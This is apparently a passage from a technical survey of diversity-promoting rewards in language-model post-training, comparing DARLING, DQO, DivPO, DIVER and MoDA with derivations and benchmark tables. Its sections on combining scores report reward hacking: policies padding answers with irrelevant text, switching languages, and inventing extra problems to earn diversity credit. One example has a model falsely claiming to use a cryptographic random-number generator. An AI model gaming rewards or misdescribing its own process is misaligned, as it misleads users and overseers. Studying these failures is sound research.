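Let R be the average reward over all clusters. In a softmax policy, the update changes the score of cluster c in proportion to

p_c · [q_c · (1 − p_c) − R]

Training comes to rest when this is zero for every cluster. Either a cluster has disappeared (p_c = 0) or its quality times one minus its share equals R. All surviving clusters must therefore have the same value of q_c(1 − p_c), which gives

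p_c = 1 − R/q_c

The shares have to add up to one, so with M surviving clusters R = (M − 1) / Σ(1/q_c).

For the three kinds of rent advice, R is 2 / (1.25 + 1.25 + 1.67) = 0.48, and the shares are 40%, 40% and 20%. These shares are stable, because a cluster that grows beyond its share earns a below-average reward and shrinks again. A fourth kind of advice could gain a share only if its quality were above 0.48, since the reward for a cluster with almost no share is nearly equal to its quality.

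Equally good clusters end with equal shares, regardless of their probabilities under the reference model. The KL-regularised objective would preserve the reference model's 9:1 ratio between two equally rewarded answers, but here it becomes 1:1. Differences in quality also have a much smaller effect than under that objective. With only two clusters, the formula makes their shares proportional to their qualities, so qualities of 0.8 and 0.6 give a 57:43 split. Exponential tilting with β = 0.04 would make the better answer about 148 times as likely as the other if the reference model gave them equal probability.

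The same mildness also lets bad answers keep some probability. If a question has one good answer of quality 0.8 and one poor answer of quality 0.2, the trained model gives the poor answer 20% of the time. This happens when a reward model gives wrong answers a little credit, but not when a checker scores them exactly zero.

The resting point also doesn't maximise the average reward. That average is highest, at 0.49, when the three kinds of rent advice make up 35%, 35% and 30% of responses. A response that joins a cluster lowers the diversity scores of the responses already there, but DARLING's update doesn't penalise it for that. The common clusters therefore stay somewhat larger than they would if training optimised the group as a whole.

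Leaving out the KL penalty is a reasonable approximation here, because Li and colleagues set its coefficient β to 0.001 for open-ended prompts and to zero for mathematics. Assuming that every cluster appears in the group is less realistic, since a kind of answer that the policy never samples gets no reward.

### Results on open-ended prompts

Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 10,000 WildChat prompts. They compared DARLING with GRPO, with DivPO, which learns from preference pairs selected for rarity, and with GRPO-Unlikeliness, which raises the reward for improbable responses.

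They measured quality with three benchmarks. In AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard 2.0, GPT-4o compares the model's answers with those of a baseline model, and the score is the model's win rate, adjusted for length or style. In EQ-Bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet compares pieces of creative writing, and the results determine a rating like those used in chess. The last column shows the number of distinct meanings in ten responses on NoveltyBench.

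| Model and training | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard, creative writing | EQ-Bench | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, before training | 31.9 | 7.1 | 636 | 5.28 |
| 8B, GRPO | 48.7 | 61.1 | 659 | 2.08 |
| 8B, DivPO | 43.5 | 54.4 | 639 | 4.34 |
| 8B, GRPO-Unlikeliness | 45.6 | 59.5 | 724 | 3.53 |
| 8B, DARLING | 55.2 | 68.8 | 905 | 5.49 |
| 70B, before training | 44.6 | 17.7 | 737 | 2.95 |
| 70B, GRPO | 73.3 | 89.7 | 1261 | 2.31 |
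| 70B, GRPO-Unlikeliness | 69.5 | 84.2 | 1346 | 3.15 |
| 70B, DARLING | 80.4 | 91.2 | 1531 | 4.26 |

For the smaller model, DARLING essentially preserved the variety of responses it had before training. The larger model started with much less variety, and DARLING increased it by almost half. Li and colleagues also tried several sampling temperatures after GRPO, but raising the temperature did not match DARLING's combination of quality and variety at either model size.

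The gains in quality are less certain than the table suggests, because the GRPO baseline divides advantages by the standard deviation and DARLING does not. When rewards in a group are close together, the division magnifies small differences, including the reward model's noise. Li and colleagues also trained the 8B model with each reward both ways:

| Reward | Divides by standard deviation | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard, creative writing | Distinct answers |
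|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | yes | 48.7 | 61.1 | 2.08 |
| Quality | no | 52.6 | 68.1 | 2.28 |
| Quality × diversity | yes | 51.6 | 69.7 | 3.35 |
| Quality × diversity | no | 55.2 | 68.8 | 5.49 |

Without the division, DARLING's lead over GRPO in creative writing falls from 7.7 points to 0.7, within the margin of error of about three points, and its lead on AlpacaEval falls from 6.4 points to 2.6. Its lead in distinct answers hardly changes, so the evidence that DARLING keeps variety without losing quality is considerably stronger than the evidence that it improves quality. On Arena-Hard's hard prompts, which cover mathematics and programming, the 8B model scored lower with DARLING (31.1) than with standard GRPO (33.9).

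### Do the reward and the benchmark share their errors?

One objection to the count of distinct answers is that the classifier behind it and the one in DARLING's reward were trained on the same human labels. Zhang and colleagues themselves labelled responses to NoveltyBench's own prompts. Li and colleagues used those labels to train a new classifier, mainly so that it could handle 8,192 tokens instead of the original's 512. Yiming Zhang is an author of both papers.

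The two classifiers are different networks, so they won't make all the same mistakes. But they share one group's idea of what counts as a difference, so any quirk in the labels could raise both the reward and the score. An example in Li and colleagues' paper shows how this might happen. A user asks for one shop that sells leather wallets and says that no explanation is necessary. Before training, the 70B model answered "Amazon" four times out of four. After DARLING, it recommended Fossil once, Coach once and Bellroy twice, each time with a long justification. Li and colleagues describe the two Bellroy answers as meaningfully distinct because the reasons differ, but this user would have seen the same shop twice. Three shops are still an improvement on one, but counting new reasons as new answers would give four.

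One DARLING ablation helps to limit how much of the gain the shared labels could explain. It replaces the classifier in the reward with a count of four-token sequences that occur in no other response in the group. This reward has no connection with the human labels, but it still raised the number of distinct answers from 2.28 to 3.59, so NoveltyBench's classifier can detect gains that don't depend on shared labels. The further rise to 5.49 with DARLING could come from a better signal of meaning, from shared errors, or from both. DARLING also produced a slightly higher share of distinct four-token sequences than the reward that targeted them (96.0% compared with 95.6%), although this measure only concerns wording.

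*Creative Priming* (Albalak, Gabriel et al., 2026) retrained DARLING and evaluated it with a stricter count. The paper sampled 64 responses to each NoveltyBench prompt and counted those that were good, distinct from one another and far from a set of reference responses. DARLING and DGRPO, a similar method that measures diversity by embedding distance, each averaged at most 16.4 such responses. The paper's own method, which leaves the responding model unchanged and trains a second model to write a short text that goes into the prompt, averaged 22.8. DARLING's reward compares responses only with others in the same group, not with a reference set, so training on it can spread probability more evenly over familiar ideas without producing an unfamiliar one.

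The best reply to the objection would be a count by people who took no part in the labelling. Without such a count, the results in mathematics are useful because they don't involve NoveltyBench.

### Results in mathematics

For mathematics, Li and colleagues trained a separate classifier to judge whether two solutions use different strategies. They collected solutions from eight models and had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a larger model than the classifier, label pairs of them. The classifier agreed with 89% of held-out labels, which also came from Llama rather than from people. An automatic checker gave each solution a quality reward of 1 or 0.

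Ordinary GRPO provides no training signal when all eight rollouts solve a problem, but DARLING still can. If the eight correct solutions fall into clusters of 5, 2 and 1, each solution in those clusters receives a reward of 0.43, 0.86 or 1, respectively, and training shifts probability towards the rarer strategies. Wrong solutions receive zero reward, even if they are unusual.

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-14B-Base on 10,000 problems and tested them on four competition sets. These are the averages, in percent:

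| Model | Measure | Before training | GRPO | DARLING |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | pass@1 | 14.3 | 23.4 | 26.9 |
| 4B | pass@128 | 50.2 | 53.4 | 61.0 |
| 14B | pass@1 | 19.3 | 32.2 | 36.1 |
| 14B | pass@128 | 55.3 | 60.0 | 70.2 |

The two models gained 7.6 and 10.2 points over GRPO at pass@128. At pass@1, the smaller model gained 3.5 points. For the larger model, the paper's text reports a gain of 1.9 points, but its full results give an average gain of 3.9. Removing the division by the standard deviation left GRPO's results in mathematics almost unchanged, so the division is not a confounding factor here.

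Three of the four sets have only 30 problems each and the fourth has 675, but the average weights all four equally. DARLING's largest gain for the 4B model was on problems from HMMT, a student competition, where pass@128 rose from 26.7% to 39.2%, or about four more problems. Still, DARLING was ahead at pass@128 on every set and at both model sizes, so luck on a few problems is unlikely to explain the whole result.

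Pass@k gives no credit for a second method, so these figures show that the policy solved more problems but not whether it solved each one in more ways. Li and colleagues plausibly attribute the higher pass@1 to the reward for rare strategies, which they say helped the policy discover solutions it would otherwise have missed.

### DQO: diversity as volume

*Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) introduces Diversity Quality Optimization (DQO), which measures how much responses differ, whereas a yes-or-no classifier treats every pair of different answers as equally different. DQO converts each of k responses into an embedding of length one and puts their dot products in a k × k table L. The determinant of L is the squared volume of the shape the embeddings span. For two embeddings, this shape is a square if they are at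 right angles and shrinks to a line, with no area, if they are identical. For three, it is a box that becomes flat, with no volume, if any embedding lies in the plane of the other two.

The idea comes from determinantal point processes, probability models in which similar items tend not to occur together. In its basic form, DQO maximises the expected value of

Σ r(x, y_i) + α · log det(L)

minus the usual KL penalty, where α sets the weight of diversity. If two responses have a similarity of s, the determinant is 1 − s². It is 1 when they are unrelated and 0 when they are identical. The logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, so a single exact repetition would overwhelm any reward for quality.

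Chen and colleagues solve this by adding the identity matrix I (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere) to L. For two responses, det(L + I) is 4 − s², which is at least 3, so its logarithm stays finite.

A second problem is that every response in the group receives credit for the whole group's diversity, so a copy gets as much as the one response that differs. This makes the updates noisy. Chen and colleagues therefore compare the group's determinant with that of the same group without response i:

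α · log[ det(L + I) / det(L₋ᵢ + I) ]

This leave-one-out term measures what response i adds to the group, and it doesn't change the average update. With two responses, removing one leaves a group of one, which has a determinant of 2.

| | Unrelated (s = 0) | Identical (s = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| det(L) | 1 | 0 |
| log det(L) | 0 | −∞ |
| det(L + I) | 4 | 3 |
| Ratio to the group without one response | 2 | 1.5 |
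| Bonus with α = 1 | 0.69 | 0.41 |

An original response thus receives 0.29 more than a copy. Chen and colleagues prove that the bonus always lies between 0 and log(1 + k). For embeddings of length one, it can't exceed log 2, or 0.69, because the ratio equals 2 minus a quantity that is never negative. In a group of four identical responses, each still receives log(5/4), or 0.22. Being original can therefore add at most 0.47 in a group of four, which is moderate compared with the quality rewards, since Chen and colleagues divide those by an empirical maximum.

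Replacing the identity matrix I with 0.1 · I widens the gap between an original response and a copy in a group of two from 0.29 to 1.75. When Chen and colleagues made this change on Dolly, a set of general instructions, the responses became far more varied, but their average quality fell from 6.56 to 3.44.

Chen and colleagues also derive the optimal distribution for the basic objective. When α equals β, the probability of a group is proportional to a determinant in which each response's reward lengthens its embedding. The determinant is large when the responses are both good and different. A language model can't reach this distribution because it samples each response independently, while the formula assumes that the members of a group are chosen together. With two equally good and unrelated answers, the optimal group of two would always contain one of each. The best an independent sampler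 can do is pick each answer half the time, so half of its groups will contain the same answer twice.

### Why average distance settled on two cities

Chen and colleagues tested the determinant against a simpler reward, the average distance between pairs of embeddings. They trained a model to recommend a city to visit, with a short reason, and sampled 100 recommendations after each kind of training.

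| Training | Cities recommended |
|---|---|
| GRPO | Tokyo 97, New York 3 |
| Average distance | New Orleans 48, Asheville 37, Budapest 8, Barcelona 7 |
| Determinant | Budapest 45, Chiang Mai 22, New Orleans 19, Hanoi 7, seven others once each |

When the reward was average distance, 85% of the recommendations were for two cities. This happened because average distance can favor repetition, as in the earlier rent example, where it ranked two answers repeated twice each above four different ones. The determinant ranks the varied set higher, with det(L + I) at about 13, compared with 9 for the repetitive set.

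The determinant has an advantage in this experiment, but comparing 11 cities with 4 overstates it. The effective number of cities, calculated as the exponential of the entropy, is 1.1 for GRPO, 3.0 for average distance and 4.6 for the determinant. Three cities made up 86% of the determinant version's recommendations.

DARLING's diversity score is also an average of pairwise distances, but it doesn't have this weakness. Its distances are either 0 or 1, so focusing on two distant clusters and neglecting the rest can't raise the score. In a large group, an even split between two clusters gives an average diversity of 0.5, and an even split among four gives 0.75. The drawback is that the score depends heavily on the classifier's threshold, because a response just beyond it gets the same credit as one with an entirely new idea.

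Another remedy is to reward each response for its distance from the most similar other response in the group, as *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) does. Two identical responses then get no diversity reward, however different the rest of the group is. The method also tells the policy which of six numbered roles to play, and compares the roles' responses to the same prompt. When asked 100 times for a shade of blue, the trained model named 40 different shades, compared with about 18 before training.

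### DQO's results on larger tasks

Chen and colleagues trained models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on four tasks: Dolly, GSM8K, news summaries and short stories. They used groups of four and α = 1. For Dolly, quality is the reward model's score, and "best of ten" is the highest score among ten responses. For GSM8K, quality is pass@1 and "best of ten" is pass@10.

| Task and training | Distinct four-token sequences | Quality of one response | Best of ten |
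|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly, PPO | 0.64 | 5.65 | 8.39 |
| Dolly, unlikeliness reward | 0.70 | 5.86 | 8.50 |
| Dolly, entropy bonus | 0.75 | 4.71 | 7.70 |
| Dolly, DQO | 0.69 | 5.92 | 8.74 |
| GSM8K, GRPO | 0.32 | 76.8 | 87.9 |
| GSM8K, entropy bonus | 0.38 | 77.0 | 92.6 |
| GSM8K, DQO | 0.42 | 76.3 | 91.2 |

DQO produced more varied responses than training on reward alone, with little or no loss in quality. Another comparison in the paper scores its quality on Dolly at 6.56 with the same settings, so differences of a few tenths should be treated with caution. Chen and colleagues conclude that DQO is the only method to do well on both tasks. This fairly describes its consistency, but the unlikeliness reward came close on Dolly and the entropy bonus was slightly more accurate on GSM8K. In mathematics, a larger weight on diversity seemed to help. With α = 5, the share of distinct four-token sequences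 rose to 0.62, pass@1 to 77.7% and pass@10 to 93.3%.

DQO rewards variety in meaning, but the diversity scores in the table's main comparison are all based on overlapping words, so they don't directly test the method's main claim. To assess meaning, Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to judge which model's responses were more diverse, and it rated DQO higher on all four tasks. They also asked people to compare the two models on 18 prompts, on a scale from 0 (favouring the baseline) to 1 (favouring DQO). The average was 0.66, and no prompt scored below 0.5, which is modest but direct evidence that people notice the difference. Chen and colleagues describe the human and automatic scores as highly correlated, but the published numbers give a correlation of only about 0.4. GPT-4o-mini's judgments therefore seem to match people's on which model is more varied, but much less on where the difference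 is large.

### What other methods treat as different

Several other methods give extra weight to rare responses, and they differ mainly in what has to be rare. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces DivPO, which keeps the loss of DPO but changes how developers choose the pairs. The policy writes a pool of responses and a reward model scores them. The preferred response is the most unusual among those near the top of the reward range, and the rejected response is the most ordinary among those near the bottom. Training therefore reinforces a rare good answer even if a common one scored slightly higher. Developers can prepare all the pairs in advance or generate new ones as the policy changes.

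Lanchantin and colleagues tried three measures of how unusual a response is: its probability under the policy, the frequency of its words, and a language model's rating. Only the last measures meaning directly. In one experiment, they asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for a random person's first name, city of birth and occupation, and it chose the name Astrid more than 10% of the time. DivPO made the answers up to 30% more diverse than the original model's and up to 45.6% more diverse than those of a model trained with ordinary DPO. Word frequency is a sensible measure for such short answers, since a different name is a different answer, but it's less suitable for long responses, where rare words may express a common idea. That may be one reason DivPO did worse than DARLING in Li and colleagues' comparison. Another may be that DivPO learns from pairs of responses instead of a reward for every response.

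Chung and colleagues (2025) proposed a diversity-weighted version of DPO for creative writing. As Chen and colleagues describe it, the method multiplies the loss on a pair by the response's average embedding distance from other responses to the same prompt, so unusual examples have more influence. It needs at least three responses per prompt and uses the same average distance that led to two cities in the earlier example. DGRPO, which Albalak and colleagues compared with DARLING, applies the idea to responses that the policy samples during training.

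Suppose a policy generates eight responses to a problem with a checkable answer. Six solve it correctly by algebra, one of them in very odd wording. The seventh solves it correctly by geometry, and the eighth gives a wrong answer.

- An unlikeliness reward raises the weight of correct responses to which the policy assigns a low probability. The oddly worded algebra may benefit as much as the geometry.
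- *Rewarding the Rare* (2026) has a language model group the solutions by strategy and gives more weight to correct solutions with a rare strategy. The geometry benefits, as it would under DARLING.
- Outcome-based exploration adds a bonus for rare final answers. The wrong response gets the bonus, and the geometry gets nothing extra because its final answer is the common one.

The unlikeliness reward's results fit this description. On GSM8K, Chen and colleagues found that it raised the share of distinct four-token sequences from 0.32 to 0.86, far more than DQO did, while pass@10 fell from 87.9% to 80.4%. In Li and colleagues' 8B experiment, it kept 3.53 distinct meanings out of ten, compared with 5.49 for DARLING. The reward takes little extra compute because the policy already calculates each response's probability, but it favors rare phrasing as well as rare ideas.

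*Rewarding the Rare* reports better pass@k and wider coverage of the strategies people normally use. Its method requires a language model to read and sort every group of solutions, and it measures rarity only among the rollouts for one problem. A strategy that appears once per group can therefore look rare each time, even if the policy uses it on every problem. DARLING and DQO have the same limitation. Outcome-based exploration has a different purpose, since correct final answers can't vary when a question has only one. Its bonus encourages the policy to try answers it has rarely given, in case one of them is right.

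DRA-GRPO is closer to DQO. It lowers a response's reward according to how similar its embedding is to those of the other responses in its group.

Any reward based on embeddings also depends on which differences the embeddings capture. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) compared a reward for embedding distance with one that scored several aspects of a story separately. The distance reward produced the highest semantic distance of all the versions tested, but scores for variety in tone and style fell substantially from their levels at the start of that training.

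## Combining diversity with quality, and how models exploit the combination

An irrelevant response usually differs from every other response in its group, so a reward for diversity alone would favour it. Methods such as DARLING and DQO therefore combine diversity with quality, and the rule for combining them determines how much quality a response can lose and still earn a higher reward for being unusual. A policy can also increase its diversity reward by varying any part of a response that the quality score doesn't measure.

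### Four ways to combine the scores

Suppose eight answers to the question about the friend's rent include six that say "lend it, with a written date" and one that says "refuse, and help her find a grant". Both kinds have a quality of 0.8. The eighth says "buy her lottery tickets" and has a quality of 0.3. DARLING's diversity score, the share of other responses that mean something different, is 0.29 for each of the six and 1 for the other two. There are four common ways to turn quality q and diversity d into one reward:

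- **Addition:** q + d, usually with a weight on d.
- **Multiplication:** q · d.
- **Threshold:** q + d if q is at least 0.5, and otherwise only q.
- **Capped, fading bonus:** q + λ · d, with d capped at 0.65. The weight λ starts at 0.1 and shrinks during training.

| Rule | Lend it (six answers) | Find a grant | Lottery tickets | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality alone | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.74 |
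| Addition | 1.09 | 1.80 | 1.30 | 1.20 |
| Multiplication | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Threshold | 1.09 | 1.80 | 0.30 | 1.08 |
| Capped bonus, λ = 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.78 |

Under addition, the lottery tickets receive a higher reward than the group average and the sensible majority receives a lower one, so GRPO would reinforce the lottery tickets and discourage the majority. Multiplication discourages both, but still rewards the lottery tickets more than the six better answers. The threshold and the capped bonus both rank the lottery tickets last. However, the capped bonus rewards the grant only 0.04 more than the common advice, so it does less to encourage good alternatives. That difference disappears as λ approaches zero.

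Multiplication has a further weakness when the quality score comes from a reward model. Under the Bradley–Terry model, only differences between scores matter, so adding 10 to every score changes no predicted preference. But it changes the products to 3.1 for the common advice, 10.8 for the grant and 10.3 for the lottery tickets, so quality hardly matters. Subtracting 1 from every score makes them all negative, and the grant then gets a lower reward than the common advice because it is rare. Li and colleagues' formula for DARLING rescales diversity but uses the reward model's score unchanged. A checker that awards 1 or 0 avoids this problem because a wrong answer gets no reward, however unusual it is.

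The result of adding the two scores depends on their units. One remedy is to standardise each score first, by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. Standardising within the group of eight would give the grant +2.11, the common advice −0.20 and the lottery tickets −0.91, so the worst answer would come last.

### DARLING's ablations

Li and colleagues compared multiplication with this standardised kind of addition. The results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct below also include their reward for unique four-token sequences (4-grams):

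| Reward | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard, creative writing | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | Distinct answers in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality alone | 48.7 | 61.1 | 33.9 | 2.08 |
| Quality + classifier | 53.2 | 69.2 | 32.7 | 5.23 |
| Quality × classifier (DARLING) | 55.2 | 68.8 | 31.1 | 5.49 |
| Quality × 4-grams | 53.8 | 71.9 | 31.3 | 3.59 |

Adding the two scores and multiplying them gave nearly equal results. Li and colleagues chose multiplication mainly because it doesn't require tuning a weight or matching the scores' scales. Since they standardised both scores before adding them, we can infer little from this result about adding the raw scores, which would have favoured the lottery tickets.

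The choice of diversity signal mattered more for variety, although the judges rated the responses about equally good. Part of the classifier's lead in distinct answers depends on whether GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. When it did, the lead was only 3.35 to 2.79.

### Adding text that the checker ignores

In mathematics, the 4-gram reward had a more obvious flaw because the policy could increase it by adding unrelated text to a correct solution. A checker awarded 1 or 0 for the final answer, and the method multiplied this by the share of the response's 4-grams that were unique in the group. A correct solution with 200 4-grams, half of them unique, would earn 0.5. If the policy appended unrelated text with another 200 unique 4-grams, the answer would still be correct, but the share would rise to 300 out of 400 and the reward to 0.75.

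Li and colleagues found that the policy often did something like this, either by switching to another language or by commenting on how difficult the problem was. In their example, the policy solves a geometry problem and then adds several paragraphs about which parts were hard, what it learned and how it would rate the question. Multiplying diversity by quality did not prevent this because every such response kept its full quality score.

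Accuracy changed less than the example might suggest. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the 4-gram policy's average pass@1 was 22.5%, slightly below ordinary GRPO's 23.4%, and its pass@128 was 54.5%, slightly above GRPO's 53.4%. DARLING scored well above both policies on each measure. Neither measure accounts for the extra paragraphs a user would have to read.

Chen and colleagues ran into the same problem with DQO, which measures diversity by meaning and adds it to the quality reward. They first trained on GSM8K with a quality reward that checked only the final answer, and the policy learned to solve the problem and then write something irrelevant. After correctly working out that Gretchen had 110 coins, for example, it began an unrelated multiple-choice question about sums of powers of five. Text on a new subject moves a response's embedding away from the others, so a semantic measure can reward padding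 too.

The first correction multiplied the diversity term by the similarity between the prompt and response embeddings, so that only relevant responses would receive a large diversity reward. The policy exploited this too. After correctly adding up Bobby's lunch and coffee breaks, it made up and solved a second problem about how long Bobby should walk his dog. The extra text was as unnecessary as before, but it was close enough to the prompt's subject to earn the bonus.

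Chen and colleagues report that the padding disappeared when they replaced the checker with a reward model that scores the whole response, though they illustrate the problem with examples and don't say how often it occurred under either reward. The padding probably disappeared because it now lowered the quality score. Under the checker it didn't, so even a tiny gain in diversity made padding worthwhile, whereas under a reward model the gain must exceed the loss in quality. In a group of four, DQO's bonus for an original response exceeds that for a copy by at most 0.47 at the usual settings. If irrelevant text lowers the scaled quality score by 0.5, no amount of originality can make up for it, but if the loss is only 0.05, padding may still increase the overall reward.

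The protection from scoring whole responses depends on how heavily diversity is weighted. Replacing the identity matrix in DQO with one-tenth of it ruined quality on Dolly, even though the reward model scored whole responses. When Chen and colleagues also halved the diversity weight α to 0.5, the quality score recovered to 6.04, close to the 6.47 measured with the full matrix at the same weight. On GSM8K, the same replacement at α = 2 lowered pass@1 from 76.7% to 63.5%.

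A reward model can also miss errors that a checker would catch. It may score a fluent wrong solution above a clumsy correct one, and it cannot verify many of the claims in a response. One of DARLING's published examples shows the second problem, although Li and colleagues present it as a sign of more varied explanations. Before training, the 70B model picked 53 all four times when asked for a number between 1 and 100. Afterwards it picked 53 twice, 67 once and 73 once. In three of these last four answers, it claimed to have used a cryptographically strong random-number generator, although it was only generating text. A classifier may count a repeated answer as new if the explanation differs, and a reward model may give the explanation a high score even if it is false. This single example doesn't show how common the problem is.

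Chen and colleagues regard the need for a reward model as a limitation, because training for reasoning usually relies on a checker instead. One could keep the checker and cut each response off at its final answer before measuring diversity. The policy would then get no diversity reward for text after the answer, though it could still pad the reasoning before it.

### DIVER's limits on the bonus

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, keep the checker and restrict the bonus. Their method, DIVER, gives response i the reward

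r_i + λ · min(d_i, σ) · c_i

where r_i is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, d_i is the response's diversity and c_i is 1 only if the answer is correct. The cap σ is 0.65, and λ is 0.1 at first and shrinks during training. A correct response therefore earns between 1 and 1.065, and a wrong one earns nothing. DIVER measures diversity in two simple ways: by how few word sequences a response shares with the others, and by the share of its formulas that no other response contains.

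Hu and colleagues also state a theorem that the bonus leaves the best policy unchanged. They treat the bonus as a sum of per-token bonuses, each equal to the change in diversity that the token causes. Such bonuses leave the best policy unchanged when they cancel out by the end of the task, but in DIVER they add up to the diversity of the finished response. The more unusual of two correct responses therefore earns more, although the original reward doesn't distinguish between them. This means the theorem can't hold as stated, and the protection comes from the limits on the bonus instead.

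The rule that only correct answers earn the bonus has good experimental support. Hu and colleagues compared four versions, which gave the bonus to correct responses, wrong responses, all responses, or all responses with a length penalty. When wrong answers could earn the bonus, responses became extremely long and test accuracy fell sharply. The length penalty kept responses short but didn't restore accuracy. The experiment didn't test the cap or the shrinking weight, which Hu and colleagues justify by arguing that the policy should explore early in training and use what it has learned later.

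Shrinking the diversity weight λ may also have less effect than intended because, as with MARA's small bonuses, GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose eight responses are all correct, and seven have a diversity score of 0.3 while the eighth has 0.65. At λ = 0.1, the rewards are 1.03 and 1.065, which become advantages of −0.38 and +2.65. At λ = 0.01, the rewards are closer together but the advantages are exactly the same. Shrinking the weight has the intended effect only in groups that also contain wrong answers. If four of the eight are wrong, then at λ = 0.1 the unusual correct response gets an advantage of +1.05 and the other correct ones get +0.98.

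With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DIVER averaged 43.1% on six sets of mathematics problems, compared with 40.7% for a version of GRPO with a looser clipping rule. At pass@32, it led by 70.5% to 67.6%. But the GRPO model's responses were more varied by all four of Hu and colleagues' measures, including two based on meaning, so more variety in the finished model can't explain DIVER's higher accuracy. The bonus may instead have led the policy to useful solutions during training.

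The correct-answers rule would not by itself stop the padding seen on GSM8K, since a correct answer followed by irrelevant text still qualifies. When Hu and colleagues had another language model rank each method's responses for completeness, consistency, relevance and efficiency, it ranked DIVER's first in 76.4% of cases, which suggests that padding wasn't a serious problem there. Measuring diversity on only the first 200, 500 or 1,000 tokens is not a good way to prevent padding, because they found it gave worse results than using the full response.

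### Six roles and a quality gate

*Forty Shades of Blue* combines a threshold with penalties for known exploits. Its method, MoDA (Mode-Conditioned Diversity Alignment), assigns the six numbered roles by placing a line such as "You are role 1" in the system prompt. The roles have no descriptions, so any differences between them must develop during training. The six roles' responses to a question form one GRPO group. After training, a user can request varied answers by using the roles, or a single ordinary answer by leaving them out.

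The reward works as follows:

1. Before training, the initial model writes five responses to each prompt, and a reward model scores them.
2. These scores set a threshold for that prompt: τ = lowest score + α · (highest score − average score).
3. A new response with score s gets a quality reward proportional to tanh((s − τ)/w). This is negative below the threshold, positive above it, and levels off for very high scores. The width w depends on the gap between the average and lowest reference scores.
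4. If s is at least τ, the response also gets a diversity reward equal to its embedding distance from the nearest of the other five. Otherwise it gets none.
5. Penalties reduce the reward for excessive length, the wrong language, bad formatting or mentioning the role label.

Suppose the initial model's five responses score 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8, and α is 0.5. The threshold is 2 + 0.5 · (8 − 5) = 3.5. A new response that scores 3 gets no diversity reward, even if it is unlike all the others, while one that scores 4 does, although it is below the initial model's average of 5. Setting the threshold separately for each prompt avoids a fixed standard that would be too strict for hard questions and too lenient for easy ones. But if all five of the initial model's responses are bad, equally bad new ones will pass the threshold.

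The paper tested Qwen3-8B, without reasoning before it answered, on open-ended questions (Infinite-Chat and NoveltyBench), scientific hypotheses (HypoBench) and abstracts of future papers (PreScience). Distance is the mean embedding distance between responses, and each benchmark has its own quality scale.

| Benchmark | Distance, initial model | Distance, DivPO | Distance, MoDA | Quality, initial model | Quality, MoDA |
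|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite-Chat | 0.132 | 0.274 | 0.482 | – | – |
| NoveltyBench | 0.224 | 0.380 | 0.470 | 4.58 | 5.47 |
| HypoBench | 0.144 | 0.198 | 0.547 | 4.03 | 3.80 |
| PreScience | 0.155 | 0.233 | 0.176 | 4.25 | 3.96 |

MoDA did well on the first three benchmarks and had little effect on PreScience. A version of DARLING trained on the same data reached a distance of 0.541 on PreScience, but its quality was only 2.33. MoDA's gains also look smaller on a measure less closely tied to the reward. Training rewarded embedding distance. When diversity was instead measured by a separate classifier, trained on labels for whether one response entails another, MoDA's Infinite-Chat score rose only from 0.400 to 0.472.

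The table has no quality scores for Infinite-Chat because *Forty Shades of Blue* instead reports average accuracy on seven general tests, which rose from 62.9% to 73.2%. Those tests use single answers without roles, so they don't measure whether the varied answers were good. Two multiple-choice tests, TruthfulQA and HellaSwag, also account for more than four-fifths of the rise. With reasoning switched on, the initial model already scored far higher on both, and MoDA's average gain on the seven tests was only one point. In that setting, the distance on Infinite-Chat reached 0.909, surprisingly high for answers to the same question, while quality on NoveltyBench fell from 4.90 to 3.39.

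### How well the gate and penalties work

The ablations in *Forty Shades of Blue* support using the gate. With a plain weighted sum of quality and diversity, a diversity weight of 1 increased variety only modestly. Weights of 10 and 100 increased it much more, but reduced accuracy when the model answered in its roles. A weight between 1 and 10 might have done better. Training on diversity alone produced the most varied responses, but accuracy in the roles collapsed.

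MoDA's mean distance was 77% higher than the initial model's with the same role prompts, so the prompts alone don't account for its variety. A model trained on quality alone was less varied than the initial model with role prompts. Handwritten personas, a single role and instructions to begin with a particular word all gave smaller gains than the numbered roles. These comparisons don't separate the effect of nearest-neighbour distance from that of average distance, or isolate the effect of the formatting penalty.

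*Forty Shades of Blue* says in its abstract that the gate prevents language switching and verbosity, but its results suggest that the gate was not enough. Without the language penalty, quality dropped in some cases because the policy mixed languages, which made its responses appear more diverse. As with the 4-gram reward, a change of language could earn credit for diversity without a new idea, even though the reward model scored each response as a whole.

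The length penalty was less effective. The reward model, from the same Skywork family as the one that removed padding from DQO's answers on GSM8K, tended to favour long responses even to simple questions. GLM-4-9B, trained with MoDA, learned to begin its responses with needless preambles such as "As a model...", and its quality on NoveltyBench fell from 4.14 to 2.74. Removing the preambles raised the score to 3.30, so they account for only about 40% of the loss.

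## Training toward a distribution specified in advance

A diversity reward pushes a policy towards more variety without specifying how much is right. A policy that simulates a fair coin may need more variety, but one that simulates a coin with a 0.5% chance of heads needs almost none. Developers who know what proportions they want can specify them and train the policy to reproduce them.

### The least-changed distribution

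Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) set out an early general version of this idea in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*. Developers choose features φ_i(x) of a text x, such as a score of 1 if it is about sport and 0 otherwise, and set a target average for each feature over everything the model writes. A target of 1 for the sport feature requires every text to be about sport. A target of 0.5 for a feature that marks female characters requires half of the texts to mention one, a condition that applies only to the texts as a set.

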